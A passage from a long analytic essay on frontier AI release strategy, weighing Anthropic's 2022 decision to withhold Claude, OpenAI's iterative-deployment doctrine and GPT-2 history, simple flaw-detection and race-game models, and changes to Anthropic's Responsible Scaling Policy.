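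The last row of the table matters more for Anthropic's doctrine, because Anthropic uses the doctrine to justify building frontier models as well as being slow to sell them. A gain from withholding Claude can't by itself justify having trained it. If having a second serious company in the field made OpenAI hurry, withholding Claude offset some of that acceleration. The events of 2022 don't show whether Anthropic's other work makes up for any that remained.

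The extra months were also not obviously useful to anyone outside the company. Anthropic could study a stronger model in peace, although it continued its safety research after it had customers. Lawmakers did not know they had extra time, so they did not use it. Perrigo points out that ChatGPT alerted regulators to the dangers Amodei had worried about for years. If so, postponing the race also postponed public attention to it, and it is not clear that this was a good trade. In 2024, Amodei described the decision as "not totally clear-cut", which seems fair.

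### A signal that few people saw

The best-known defence of the delay treats it as a costly signal of Anthropic's commitment to safety, an argument that does not depend on how many months the delay gained. It comes from *Decoding Intentions*, published in October 2023 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions that the sender must make good on or suffer a political, reputational or monetary loss. It describes four kinds: tying one's own hands with a public commitment, sunk costs borne at the outset, instalment costs that fall due later, and reducible costs, which the sender bears up front but may earn back. CSET classed the delay of Claude as an instalment cost because Anthropic gave up future revenue that it could not expect to recover. It inferred that Anthropic aimed to promote careful norms in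 the industry and not to win a larger share of the market later.

Holding Claude back does not fit the definition well. Anthropic had not told the public that it would delay the model, so it could have launched on any day in October 2022 without breaking its word or losing anything by changing its mind. The financial cost came from continuing the delay. CSET still has a point on the simpler cost test, since a company that cared only about revenue would have been more likely to launch.

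But a signal has to reach someone who can tell what it means. In the autumn of 2022 the audience was Anthropic's staff, perhaps some investors and friends of the company, and whoever at OpenAI had heard the rumours. To OpenAI, a rival holding back a finished chatbot would look just like one about to launch it. If Hao and Warzel's account is correct, people at OpenAI assumed Anthropic was about to launch, which is close to the opposite of what CSET later inferred from the delay. CSET warns that signals can be noisy and may confuse some audiences.

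The public could first read about the decision in March 2023, after the delay was over, in two sentences of a very long post, under a heading about capabilities research. The story reached people who worked on AI safety, and in the autumn it reached a wider audience by accident. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the paper, sat on OpenAI's board, and the paper praised Anthropic for avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release appeared to have spurred. The Star-Advertiser's *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence* describes the conflict this caused at OpenAI. The following month the board dismissed Altman for four and a half days. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* cites a New Yorker report that he had set board members against each other to try to remove Toner, with whom he was in dispute over the paper.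 Many readers of the general press must have learned this way, a year late, that Anthropic had once held a chatbot back.

So the delay later helped Anthropic's reputation and may have influenced how other companies behaved, but as a signal it can't have restrained anyone in 2022. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), which discusses how AI companies can show good intentions, asks how hard a signal would be to send without performing the associated action. Saying later that a product was held back out of caution is fairly easy, since a company whose product was merely unfinished could say the same. The rumours at OpenAI are some evidence that Claude existed before ChatGPT. Outsiders mostly have Anthropic's word for how good it was and how close it was to ready.

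The sacrifice is also easy to overstate in hindsight. Perrigo estimates that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and writes that Amodei knew at the time that a release could bring fame and fortune. But OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as a low-key research preview, and it drew more than a million users within days. If OpenAI did not foresee that response, Amodei is unlikely to have foreseen it in August. How much the decision reveals about his priorities depends on what he expected to lose, which must have been a good deal less than what Anthropic lost.

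Anthropic could have sent a clearer signal by announcing in the summer of 2022 that it had a capable chatbot and stating its conditions for release. This would have tied its hands in CSET's sense. It would also have confirmed to every competitor that such a chatbot worked, and they might have copied it, as others copied GPT-2 in 2019. Anthropic could instead have told OpenAI and Google privately that it would wait as long as they did. This would have worked only if both companies believed Anthropic and also wanted to wait, and an agreement between competitors to keep a product off the market may break antitrust law.

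## OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment

In June 2020, seven months after publishing the full GPT-2, OpenAI began letting outside developers use its much stronger successor, GPT-3. Instead of publishing the weights, it offered access through an API so it could see how customers used the model. It later charged for this access. Most of the lessons OpenAI has since drawn from releasing models come from hosted services like this one. Over the years, OpenAI has also changed how it uses GPT-2 in its argument for iterative deployment.

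### From GPT-3 to a doctrine

OpenAI first released GPT-3 as a private beta with a small number of users, according to its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (Brundage et al., 2022). It reviewed what customers planned to build, limited how much text they could generate, and tested riskier uses with a few of them first. OpenAI wrote that deployment had taught it "far more than would have been possible through research alone" about safety and misuse.

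OpenAI's main evidence for iterative deployment was that it had wrongly predicted how people would misuse its models. It had prepared for people to write political propaganda with GPT-3 and malware with Codex, its model for writing code. It stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3, but they had a much wider range of purposes, such as advertising dubious medical products or roleplaying racist fantasies. OpenAI had also capped the length of GPT-3's output, because earlier propaganda campaigns had relied on long misleading articles. A pilot study then found that the cap had little effect on how often people broke the rules, and OpenAI came to suspect that short posts promoting misleading content were the greater risk.

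In a footnote to the 2022 post, OpenAI said that it was not recommending the same approach for every developer or every possible AI system, and that some models would benefit more than others from study before deployment. OpenAI also admitted that it had filtered toxic text out of GPT-3's training data less aggressively than it might have, because it had thought of the model as an internal research project.

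A year later, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) applied the approach to the arrival of AGI. It argued that a gradual transition is better than a sudden one because it gives people and governments time to adapt while the stakes are fairly low. Releasing weaker systems first would help to avoid situations in which the world has "one shot to get it right". OpenAI added that it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted, but it did not say what would count as a shift.

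In *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025), OpenAI explained iterative deployment by contrasting two views of AI progress. In a discontinuous world, AI goes suddenly from solving toy problems to transforming society, and developers can only prepare by practising on weak systems, treating them with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI says it did this with GPT-2. In a continuous world, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI called the launch of ChatGPT a Rorschach test because people who expected a sudden jump thought it harmed safety, while people who expected steady progress saw a chance to learn.

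OpenAI had not previously attributed its handling of GPT-2 to an outdated view. The 2022 post lists GPT-2 among OpenAI's early research on misuse and does not call its handling a mistake, and the 2023 text argues for iterative deployment without citing GPT-2.

### The premises, and what GPT-2 says about them

OpenAI does not set the argument out in steps, but the 2025 version seems to need four premises:

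1. AI progress is continuous, so each system is only somewhat more capable than the last.
2. The flaws and misuse of today's system are a good guide to those of the next.
3. The developer and society can recover from the harm a release does.
4. Release teaches things that limited access cannot.

If all four are true, a developer that withholds a finished model loses lessons it needs and prevents only harm it could have repaired.

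A single model like GPT-2 can't show whether progress is continuous. Progress can also be smooth over time and still reach the public in large steps. If capability rises at a steady rate, the size of each step is that rate multiplied by the time between releases, so fast progress or a long gap makes today's model a worse guide to the next. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports a similar point from Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. He thought that iterative deployment works best with very frequent releases and minor changes between them, and that some of OpenAI's systems might differ too much from their predecessors.

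The writer Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, on his blog TheZvi. He does not expect AI to change the world overnight, but he thinks several abrupt changes have already happened, including GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. He worries about a change after which existing precautions stop working or no longer match the threat. That could happen even if AI improves smoothly, just as water warms steadily until it boils.

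OpenAI has never claimed that progress will stay gradual. In 2023 it wrote that an AGI able to speed up its own development could bring major changes surprisingly quickly, and that it expected the final stages of the transition to be fast. That prospect is closer now. In September 2026, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI reported that experiments per researcher had reached a record in August and that AI agents were doing much of the troubleshooting. People still set the research priorities, and more than half of the tasks that agents completed in four to eight hours had needed human help. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* says that AI systems may do a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028. OpenAI also wants the world to be able to slow frontier development when safety needs time to catch up, which is hard to reconcile with a general rule that deployment aids safety.

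Scott Alexander objected to the pace of OpenAI's releases. In Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, he argued that a company that really wanted a gradual transition would release one model, wait until society had adapted and researchers had learned what they could from it, and then release another. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February 2023, and was about to announce GPT-4.

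Alexander also tried to make the best case for going fast. If researchers find most of the efficient methods early, he suggested, further progress will depend on building larger computers, which is slow and hard to hide. That would leave more time to study AI slightly smarter than people before anyone could build AI much smarter than people. If researchers hold back, many of these methods will remain undiscovered, and a later AI system might find them all at once. Alexander was sceptical of this and similar arguments because they rely on companies slowing down when it matters most. The safety researchers he had spoken to said they already had as much work as they could handle with existing models.

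GPT-2 provides more evidence on whether one system's problems predict the next one's, and that evidence is mixed for OpenAI's argument. Much of the 2019 research concerned propaganda, and the same worry shaped OpenAI's first rules for GPT-3, but people misused GPT-3 in more varied ways. However, OpenAI could not observe how people used GPT-2, so the failed prediction came from research rather than experience with users.

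Data from people's use of OpenAI's released models helped make GPT-4 safer. The *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI's document on the model's risks and the company's precautions, describes how. To teach GPT-4 which requests to refuse, OpenAI mainly used requests that users had sent to its earlier models, with their consent. To make GPT-4 more accurate, it used ChatGPT answers that people had flagged as false. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. Some of that improvement came from other sources, including prompts written by testers, and OpenAI does not report how much each source contributed.

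The premise about prediction is in some tension with the premise about learning from release. If each release surprises the developer, the developer can't have learned everything it needed to know from the previous one. The two premises can both hold when the problem comes mostly from people, since someone who sends spam with GPT-3 will probably send spam with GPT-4. They are harder to reconcile when the problem comes from a capability the old model lacked.

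The GPT-2 release provides almost no evidence about whether the world can recover from harm, because OpenAI found no serious harm. Recovery also depends on the kind of release. Mowshowitz distinguishes open iterative deployment, in which the developer publishes the weights, from closed deployment, in which it can still switch the model off. He thinks a responsible company can be far more aggressive with closed deployment. In the 2025 text, OpenAI says the possible consequences include an "irrecoverable loss of human thriving" and allows for more restricted release if the risks become unacceptable. So the argument covers only models whose worst likely harm is repairable, and somebody has to judge which models those are before they are released.

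The remaining claim is that developers learn things from release that they cannot learn from limited access. GPT-2 is slight evidence against this, because much of what OpenAI learned in 2019 came from its own tests and its research partners, and it could see little that public use added. The evidence from GPT-3 is stronger but supports a narrower claim. OpenAI had only recently ended the waiting list for its API when it published its lessons in March 2022, so most of the people it caught misusing GPT-3 had probably been through an approval process. This kind of API access is in the middle of Solaiman's scale from fully closed to fully open. OpenAI compared deployment with "research alone", and it makes a good case that real users reveal things that researchers miss, but it does not show that OpenAI needed to give everyone access.

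### Brundage's objection

Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had been closely involved in the GPT-2 decision and had left the company by March 2025. He praised most of the new text but accused OpenAI of rewriting the history of GPT-2. He wrote that the release was entirely consistent with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it, since OpenAI published the model in steps and shared what it had learned at each one. Many security experts had thanked the company for its caution, none of which, he said, was based on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly.

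He also worried about the purpose of the new account. In it, OpenAI seemed to him to treat concerns as alarmist and to require overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before acting on them, and "otherwise, just keep shipping". He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI, and said that if he still worked at OpenAI, he would be asking why the company had written the passage this way.

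The documents from 2019 mostly support his account of the history. OpenAI said it feared misuse, which is a reasonable fear whether AGI comes suddenly or slowly. He is less exact about the steps, because OpenAI had not announced any stages in February 2019, though the release did become iterative. He is hardly an opponent of the doctrine, since he helped write its 2022 version.

OpenAI's best reply is that it was never thinking only about GPT-2. According to MIT Technology Review in August 2019, the company maintained that withholding the model was an important experiment in how to handle high-stakes research. Such an experiment is partly a rehearsal for more dangerous models, which fits the later description of practising with outsized caution. Brundage is also a better source on the policy discussions he took part in than on what every colleague believed. The reply supports the claim that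 OpenAI was rehearsing but not the claim that it expected a sudden jump, since someone who expects steady progress also has good reason to rehearse while mistakes do little harm.

Mowshowitz quotes a slightly different wording of the passage, probably an earlier one, in which belief in a sudden jump leads to "a level of caution disproportionate to their apparent power". The version on OpenAI's website treats the extra caution more favorably, as a source of "safety lessons". Both versions attribute the caution to a belief in discontinuity, and Brundage denies that attribution.

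The dispute matters beyond the history because a burden of proof would make it impossible to justify withholding a model in advance if a company also believed that evidence of danger comes only from release. OpenAI does not say this. It wrote in the same 2025 text that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise, and in September 2026 it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models without waiting for a public release to go wrong. Brundage's worry is better read as a concern about emphasis, and about which passage a product team under pressure would choose to quote.

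Mowshowitz draws a different lesson from GPT-2. He argues that developers who respond to exponential growth only once they can see its effects will always respond too late. In February 2019, nobody knew what publishing the full model would do, and critics wanted OpenAI to publish it immediately, even though OpenAI could not have withdrawn it afterwards. Publishing it turned out to have little effect, but the concerns look silly only in hindsight. Mowshowitz still agrees with iterative deployment for current models, given proper precautions, because he thinks making them available does more good than harm. He agrees with it only as long as developers also use it to work out when to stop.

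Trager also thought it strange for OpenAI to distance itself from theoretical proofs of safety when it could use every tool available. This is a little unfair, because OpenAI wrote of learning from deployment "rather than just theoretical principles", which leaves room for theory. He also felt that the company was preparing justifications for future actions that its earlier standards might not have allowed. This complaint is harder to answer, because OpenAI explained why it had changed its mind but did not show that its new standards would have produced a better decision in 2019.

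### How much use it takes to find a flaw

The claim that release teaches more than testing has some simple mathematics behind it. Suppose that a model has a flaw which appears at random in a proportion *p* of sessions, and that the developer would recognise it on sight. The chance of finding it in *n* sessions is then

chance of at least one case = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If the flaw appears once in a million sessions, 10,000 test sessions have about a 1% chance of finding it, while a hundred million public sessions would produce about 100 cases. If the flaw appears once in 10,000 sessions, the chance of finding it in 10,000 test sessions rises to about 63%. The table also includes a middle option, in which a developer gives limited access to enough people to produce three million sessions.

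| How often the flaw appears | Chance that 10,000 tests find it | Chance that 3 million limited-access sessions find it | Average number of cases in 100 million public sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | Almost 100% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1% | 95% | 100 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01% | 3% | 1 |

As OpenAI says, real use is clearly better than a small test at finding a flaw that appears once in a million sessions. But limited access would very probably find it too, after about three cases instead of 100. Thirty thousand users with 100 sessions each would be enough. The developer needs something close to full public use only to find much rarer flaws.

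Random sessions are also a poor model of testing, because good testers look for trouble. If their prompts made a one-in-a-million flaw 100 times more likely to appear, 10,000 tests would again find it 63% of the time. But some flaws appear only in circumstances that testers and early customers don't create, such as months of conversation with a lonely user or a trick that nobody has invented yet. More testing of the same kind won't find these flaws. This is the best argument for wider release, and it depends more on how varied the users are than on how many there are.

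The developer can also act before a publicly released model has produced 100 cases of the flaw. Suppose there are a million sessions a day, so the flaw appears about once a day, and users report one case in ten. The first report will arrive after about ten cases on average. If the developer then needs five days to fix the problem, there will be about 15 cases in total. If users report only one case in a hundred, perhaps because the flaw is a false but convincing answer, there is a 37% chance that nobody reports any of the first 100. How much a company learns from release therefore depends heavily on whether users notice the flaw and whether the company pays attention to their reports.

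Whether 100 cases is too many depends on how much harm each one does. A hundred rude answers are an acceptable way to find out that a chatbot is sometimes rude. Giving a hundred people dangerous medical advice is much worse, and the developer should limit access or test more if either would find the flaw first. If a single case could help someone to start an epidemic, even the one expected case in the table's last row is too many. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, told Nolan that OpenAI's approach was "reckless experimenting on the public". That seems too strong for a rude chatbot, but it is fair for a release that could foreseeably lead to deaths that a smaller trial could have prevented.

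If a flaw never appears in *n* random test sessions, the developer can be about 95% confident that its true rate is below 3/*n*. Ten thousand clean sessions therefore rule out only flaws more common than about one in 3,300, and a flaw just below that rate would appear about 30,000 times in 100 million public sessions. To limit the flaw to 100 public cases, the developer would need three million clean sessions first, and to limit it to a single case it would need 300 million, which is more than the release itself. Neither random testing nor gradual release can provide enough assurance against the worst harms, so the developer needs other evidence, such as evidence that the model lacks the relevant ability even when experts try hard to draw it out. A company could use numbers like these to set the stopping rule that Mowshowitz asks for, by saying in advance how many cases of which kind would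 make it halt a release.

### The GPT-4 forecasts

These calculations include only the harm that a flaw does to users and the people around them. A release also affects other developers, and switching off an API does not reverse that. Mowshowitz makes this point about ChatGPT, arguing that its main effects were to start a rush of investment and turn OpenAI into a product company. These effects depend little on whether AI progress is continuous.

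OpenAI had tried to estimate this kind of effect before it released GPT-4 in March 2023. In the system card, OpenAI defines acceleration risk as the danger that racing will lower safety standards, spread bad norms and make advanced AI arrive sooner. It cites this risk as one reason it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions before the launch. It also recruited forecasters, chosen for their records in forecasting competitions, to predict how changing features of the launch, such as its timing, its publicity and the way OpenAI sold access, would affect concrete indicators of acceleration risk.

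The forecasters thought that several changes would reduce acceleration, including delaying the release by another six months and publicizing it less than GPT-3. OpenAI said it had learned from recent launches that keeping quiet has a limited effect when a product offers people something new and easy to use, which sounds like a reference to ChatGPT. It gave no reason for rejecting the longer delay. A separate evaluation found that GPT-4's most likely international effect would be to increase demand for competing products in other countries.

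OpenAI may have had good reasons not to wait. The forecasters predicted that a delay would reduce acceleration, but that doesn't mean the delay would have been worthwhile. Keeping GPT-4 back would also have left people using GPT-3.5, which was more willing to answer harmful requests, and the race was already under way. But these are guesses at OpenAI's reasoning, and the system card doesn't give the size of the effect the forecasters expected, so outsiders can't tell how large a benefit OpenAI turned down.

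OpenAI deserves credit for publishing a finding that counted against its own plans. The risk of a race between developers has since become less prominent in its case for release. In 2023 the company included "accelerating an unsafe race" among the downsides that could make it change its approach to deployment. In 2025 it sorted the dangers of AI into misuse, misaligned systems and social disruption, with no separate category for a race.

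Nobody can check the forecast about a longer delay, because the delay never happened. OpenAI presumably also had forecasts for the launch it went ahead with. If it had published them along with the indicators, outsiders could have checked the forecasts' accuracy within a year or so and learned how far to trust OpenAI's other forecasts.

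## Anthropic's argument for a race to the top

OpenAI asked forecasters how launching GPT-4 would affect the race between AI developers. Anthropic's founders feared the same race, but they entered it to try to change what developers must do to win. Dario Amodei told Perrigo that he wanted to pull the industry in a direction "where everyone can be the good guy".

### From frontier models to safer rivals

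Anthropic has never numbered the steps of its theory, but its documents and interviews support this version:

1. Safety researchers need frontier models to experiment on.
2. Frontier models are so expensive that only a company with large revenue or investment can keep building them.
3. If a careful company succeeds in the market, customers, employees and lawmakers will demand similar care from its rivals.
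4. The safety gained in this way is worth more than the harm the company does by adding to the race.

In March 2023 Anthropic gave four reasons for the first step. First, the most serious dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability. Second, some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers using a written list of principles. Third, researchers need to see how safety methods change as models grow. Fourth, if large models are very dangerous, somebody will need a large model to prove it. Jared Kaplan, a physicist and Anthropic co-founder, told Vox that year that a lack of experiments on frontier models was badly holding back safety research.

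These are good reasons for giving safety researchers access to strong models. It is less clear that their employer has to build the models, or that the models have to be the strongest in the world. In May 2024 Anthropic reported finding millions of "features", combinations of artificial neurons that represent individual concepts, inside Claude 3 Sonnet, then its mid-sized model. A company a year behind could probably have done the same work a year later. Anthropic's best reply is that this kind of research requires a model's weights, which its competitors do not share, and that a year's delay may matter a great deal if progress is fast.

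The second step has held up well. Anthropic had raised $1.45 billion by the summer of 2023 and, according to a leaked pitch deck, was seeking up to $5 billion more over two years. A year later Amodei told Perrigo that Claude 3 had cost between $30 million and $300 million to train, and that the next generations would cost about $1 billion and then $10 billion. Vox pointed out that the need to raise billions for safety research could look "more than a little self-serving". That need also makes the company depend on investors and customers, who may want something other than safety.

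The third step is the core of the theory and the hardest to establish in advance. The fourth has received the least argument. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it must avoid both speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology and falling so far behind that its research became irrelevant. It called this a balancing act but did not say how anyone could tell if it had failed to keep that balance.

Anthropic also said that if making advanced AI safe turned out to be nearly impossible, it would gather evidence of this and "sound the alarm" so that governments and other institutions could stop the development of dangerous systems. Amodei told Perrigo in 2024 that he could not yet credibly claim a clear and present danger. This part of the plan depends on strong evidence emerging before the danger becomes severe.

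### What 2022 could have taught

Most of the theory behind the race to the top is older than Claude. OpenAI's 2018 charter argued that the company needed to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. It also warned of a late race that left no time for precautions. Amodei was a senior figure at OpenAI when it adopted the charter. By the summer of 2022 he feared a race enough to hold back a finished product, so he believed races were dangerous before he saw the outcome of that decision.

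Anthropic can fairly draw a narrower lesson from 2022, that a company loses out in the market if it shows restraint alone. Amodei compared the decision to the prisoner's dilemma, a game theory problem in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both would do better if neither did. "I want to change the ecosystem so there is no prisoner's dilemma", he told Perrigo.

Even this was more a confirmed prediction than a discovery, but the prediction could have failed if ChatGPT had flopped or Anthropic had quickly caught up with it. The withholding of Claude in 2022 supports the view of the problem behind the race to the top. It provides no evidence about whether a company can change its rivals' behaviour by competing with them, because Anthropic had not yet competed.

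### Clark's second look at GPT-2

Jack Clark, who had signed OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 and now ran policy at Anthropic, reconsidered the decision to withhold GPT-2 on its fifth anniversary. In his newsletter, *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024), he concluded that every misuse OpenAI had listed eventually happened, but mostly with much better models released far later. The effects had so far been less serious than he expected. He thought the most disruptive use was probably the mass production of low-grade text to make money online, which OpenAI had not listed as malicious.

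He had imagined what an evil version of OpenAI would do with the technology, but few organisations have that much skill and money. By his account, misuse spread when companies offered interfaces that anyone could use, such as ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude website. If he is right, withholding a simple chatbot in 2022 addressed a more important source of misuse than withholding GPT-2's weights in 2019.

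Clark also suspects that the partial release of GPT-2 backfired. People saw OpenAI depart from the field's norms and built copies to prove it wrong, and he thinks there would have been fewer copies if OpenAI had simply published the model. He is probably right, since nobody needs to replicate a model they can download, but that doesn't show that publishing would have reduced misuse. Misuse depends on how many people can use a model of this quality, and publishing GPT-2 in February 2019 would have raised that number immediately.

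His point about cost is stronger. He estimated, after doubling both figures to be careful, that training GPT-2 cost $100,000 in 2019 and would have cost $500 by 2024. A developer cannot keep a capability scarce for long when its price falls 200-fold in five years.

OpenAI now attributes its caution over GPT-2 to a mistaken belief that progress would be sudden. Clark instead blames overconfidence about when harms would arrive and how bad they would be. Such overconfidence is a problem for anyone who regulates based on forecasts. He had come to disagree with proposals to license AI developers, restrict large open models, pause development worldwide or create new agencies to approve releases. He preferred measures that would help in almost any future, above all having governments monitor what AI systems can do.

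This fits awkwardly with the prisoner's dilemma. If a company that holds back alone loses out in the market, the obvious remedy is a rule that binds every company, but Clark distrusted several of the strongest proposals for one. Anthropic's theory needs lawmakers to act at some point, yet Clark, who headed its policy work, thought in 2024 that a little regulation would achieve a lot. He conceded that significant regulation might become necessary if AI kept improving as he expected.

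### The dilemma with numbers

Some invented payoffs illustrate what Anthropic hopes to change. Two companies each choose between being careful and rushing. If both are careful, each gets 3, and if both rush, each gets 2. A company that rushes alone gets 4, and its careful rival gets 0. The change is to add a reward *b* for being careful, which might come from customers who trust the company's product, researchers who want to work there, or a law that makes carelessness expensive.

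| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Company is careful** | 3 + *b* each | Company gets *b*, rival gets 4 |
| **Company rushes** | Company gets 4, rival gets *b* | 2 each |

If its rival is careful, a company does better by being careful too when 3 + *b* is more than 4, so *b* has to exceed 1. If its rival rushes, *b* has to exceed 2. When *b* is below 1, each company does better by rushing whatever the other does, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma. When *b* is above 2, each company always does better by being careful, and the dilemma is gone, as Amodei wants.

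Between 1 and 2, each company should do whatever it expects the other to do. If it thinks its rival will be careful with probability *q*, care gives it 3*q* + *b* on average and rushing gives it 2 + 2*q*. Care is better when

*q* > 2 − *b*

With a reward of 1.2, being careful makes sense for a company only if it is more than 80% confident that its rival will be careful too. With a reward of 1.8, 20% confidence is enough. A modest increase in the reward can therefore make a large difference if the companies already partly trust each other, but very little if they don't.

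In 2022 *b* was evidently small. OpenAI launched first and got something like the 4, while Anthropic was left with a good reputation among people who worked on AI safety. But this may not tell us much about the reward for care in general, because so few people knew about the delay. Customers can't reward a company for withholding a product anyway, because they have nothing to buy.

AI companies can exercise care through safeguards or restraint. Safeguards are part of the product, such as filters that stop a chatbot from explaining how to make a nerve agent. A bank may pay more for a safer chatbot, so a company that sells well can raise the reward for safeguards. Restraint means not training or not releasing a model. Staff, investors with unusual priorities and governments can still reward restraint, but the company gives up sales for as long as it holds back. Anthropic's bet that safer technology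 makes more money is plausible for safeguards, but there is much less reason to expect competition to make restraint profitable.

### Two earlier models of a race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 Oxford technical report published in a journal in 2016. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Safety slows the team down, and the fastest team builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding disaster. Teams also feel some enmity toward one another, ranging from 0, where a team is just as happy for a rival to succeed as to succeed itself, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

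When two teams know each other's capabilities, the model gives a neat result:

leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

To overtake the leader, the runner-up has to set its safety level below the leader's by more than the size of the lead. If the runner-up does not much mind losing, the extra risk is not worth taking, so the leader can be careful. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity (how much a team minds losing) of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. If enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster.

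The model counts against joining the race in order to improve it, because an extra team tends to narrow the gap between the two leaders. If capabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and enmity is at its maximum, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 75% with three. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, which is a problem for a company that publishes benchmark scores with every launch.

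Anthropic can object that safety only slows teams down in this model. The model has no customers who prefer a safer product, so it rules out a race to the top by assumption. It also gives every team the same enmity, though the runner-up's desire to win limits how cautious the leader can be. In this model, a company that would rather lose than take dangerous risks to win does the most good just behind the leader, because its patience allows the leader to slow down. If it leads and a reckless rival is second, it faces the same pressure as any other leader.

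In July 2019, midway through the release of GPT-2, Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield took a more hopeful view in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They agreed that competition could lead companies to spend too little on safety, but they treated this as a collective action problem, and such problems vary in difficulty. They listed five things that make cooperation more likely: trust that others will cooperate, a large shared benefit when everyone does, a small loss for anyone who cooperates alone, a small gain for anyone who takes advantage of others' cooperation, and a bad shared outcome when nobody cooperates.

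Trust corresponds to *q* in the example above, and the other four factors to the numbers 3, 0, 4 and 2. Anthropic's theory concentrates on *b*, but changing these four numbers can work just as well. Suppose a law or an agreement raised the payoff of a lone careful company from 0 to 1, perhaps by limiting how far a rival could pull ahead. A company facing a rival that rushes would then need a reward of only 1 to stay careful, instead of 2. Askell and her co-authors recommended joint safety research, more openness to outside oversight, and better incentives. A company can pursue these without leading the market, although it would need enough standing for others to want to cooperate with it.

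### Staying near the frontier without pushing it

Some people believed that Anthropic had promised to stay just behind the leading AI company, where a careful company might do the most good. The pseudonymous writer Gwern recalled discussing the subject with Amodei in late October 2022, while Anthropic was holding Claude back. He came away thinking that the company would build models at or beyond the frontier for research, release only its second-best, and wait for others to release better models before it caught up. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, also understood the company to have committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch", according to the 2024 forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*.

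The releases of 2023 fitted this understanding, since both the first Claude and Claude 2 were weaker than GPT-4. Amodei was less definite in public. He said on a Future of Life Institute podcast that Anthropic should not race ahead or build models far bigger than everyone else's, but should do its safety work on models reasonably close to the state of the art. Anthropic sounded more ambitious in its leaked pitch deck for investors, where it argued that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. The deck and the assurances are compatible if Anthropic meant to train the best models and release weaker ones, but few investors reading the deck would have expected that.

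In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and advertised that it outperformed its peers on most common benchmarks. Critics accused the company of misleading Moskovitz and others. Defenders replied that Opus was only slightly better than GPT-4, which was a year old, and that Anthropic had made no promise. *Anthropic AI made the right call*, a post on the same controversy, argued that people whose main fear was superhuman AI should welcome the release. A commenter on another copy of the post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* later asked Anthropic whether it had a policy of not releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art. Anthropic said it did not, and that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond the state of the art when it came out.

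No public document contains the promise, and even the post that reports Moskovitz's impression says that it was "not a hard public commitment". The evidence is people's memories of private conversations. Still, two well-informed people independently came away with much the same idea, which fits Anthropic's explanation that it released Claude once the gap to the best public systems had narrowed. Most likely, staying behind was Anthropic's real strategy in 2022, and the company dropped it at some point after ChatGPT without announcing the change. People who had joined or funded the company because of that strategy had good reason to want an announcement.

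The theory gives Anthropic a reason to drop the strategy, because a company that always sells the second-best model earns less and its competitors have less reason to copy it. But once Anthropic is willing to lead, little in the first three steps limits how hard it should race. After September 2023, Anthropic relied on its Responsible Scaling Policy to set that limit.

### What changed in version 3.0

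The original RSP consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a dangerous capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards in place, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). If it could not have them ready in time, it would pause. Anthropic specified the lower levels in detail and left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, intending to fill them in later. In May 2025, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* criticized the company for releasing Claude 4 Opus after dropping an early promise about defining ASL-4. Anthropic had disclosed the change, but only in a marked-up copy of the policy.

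The pledge to pause always had an exception, whose history Williams and Freund trace in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. At first the exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor on course to cause an imminent global catastrophe. Anthropic widened the exception in the policy's second version so that the company could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones.

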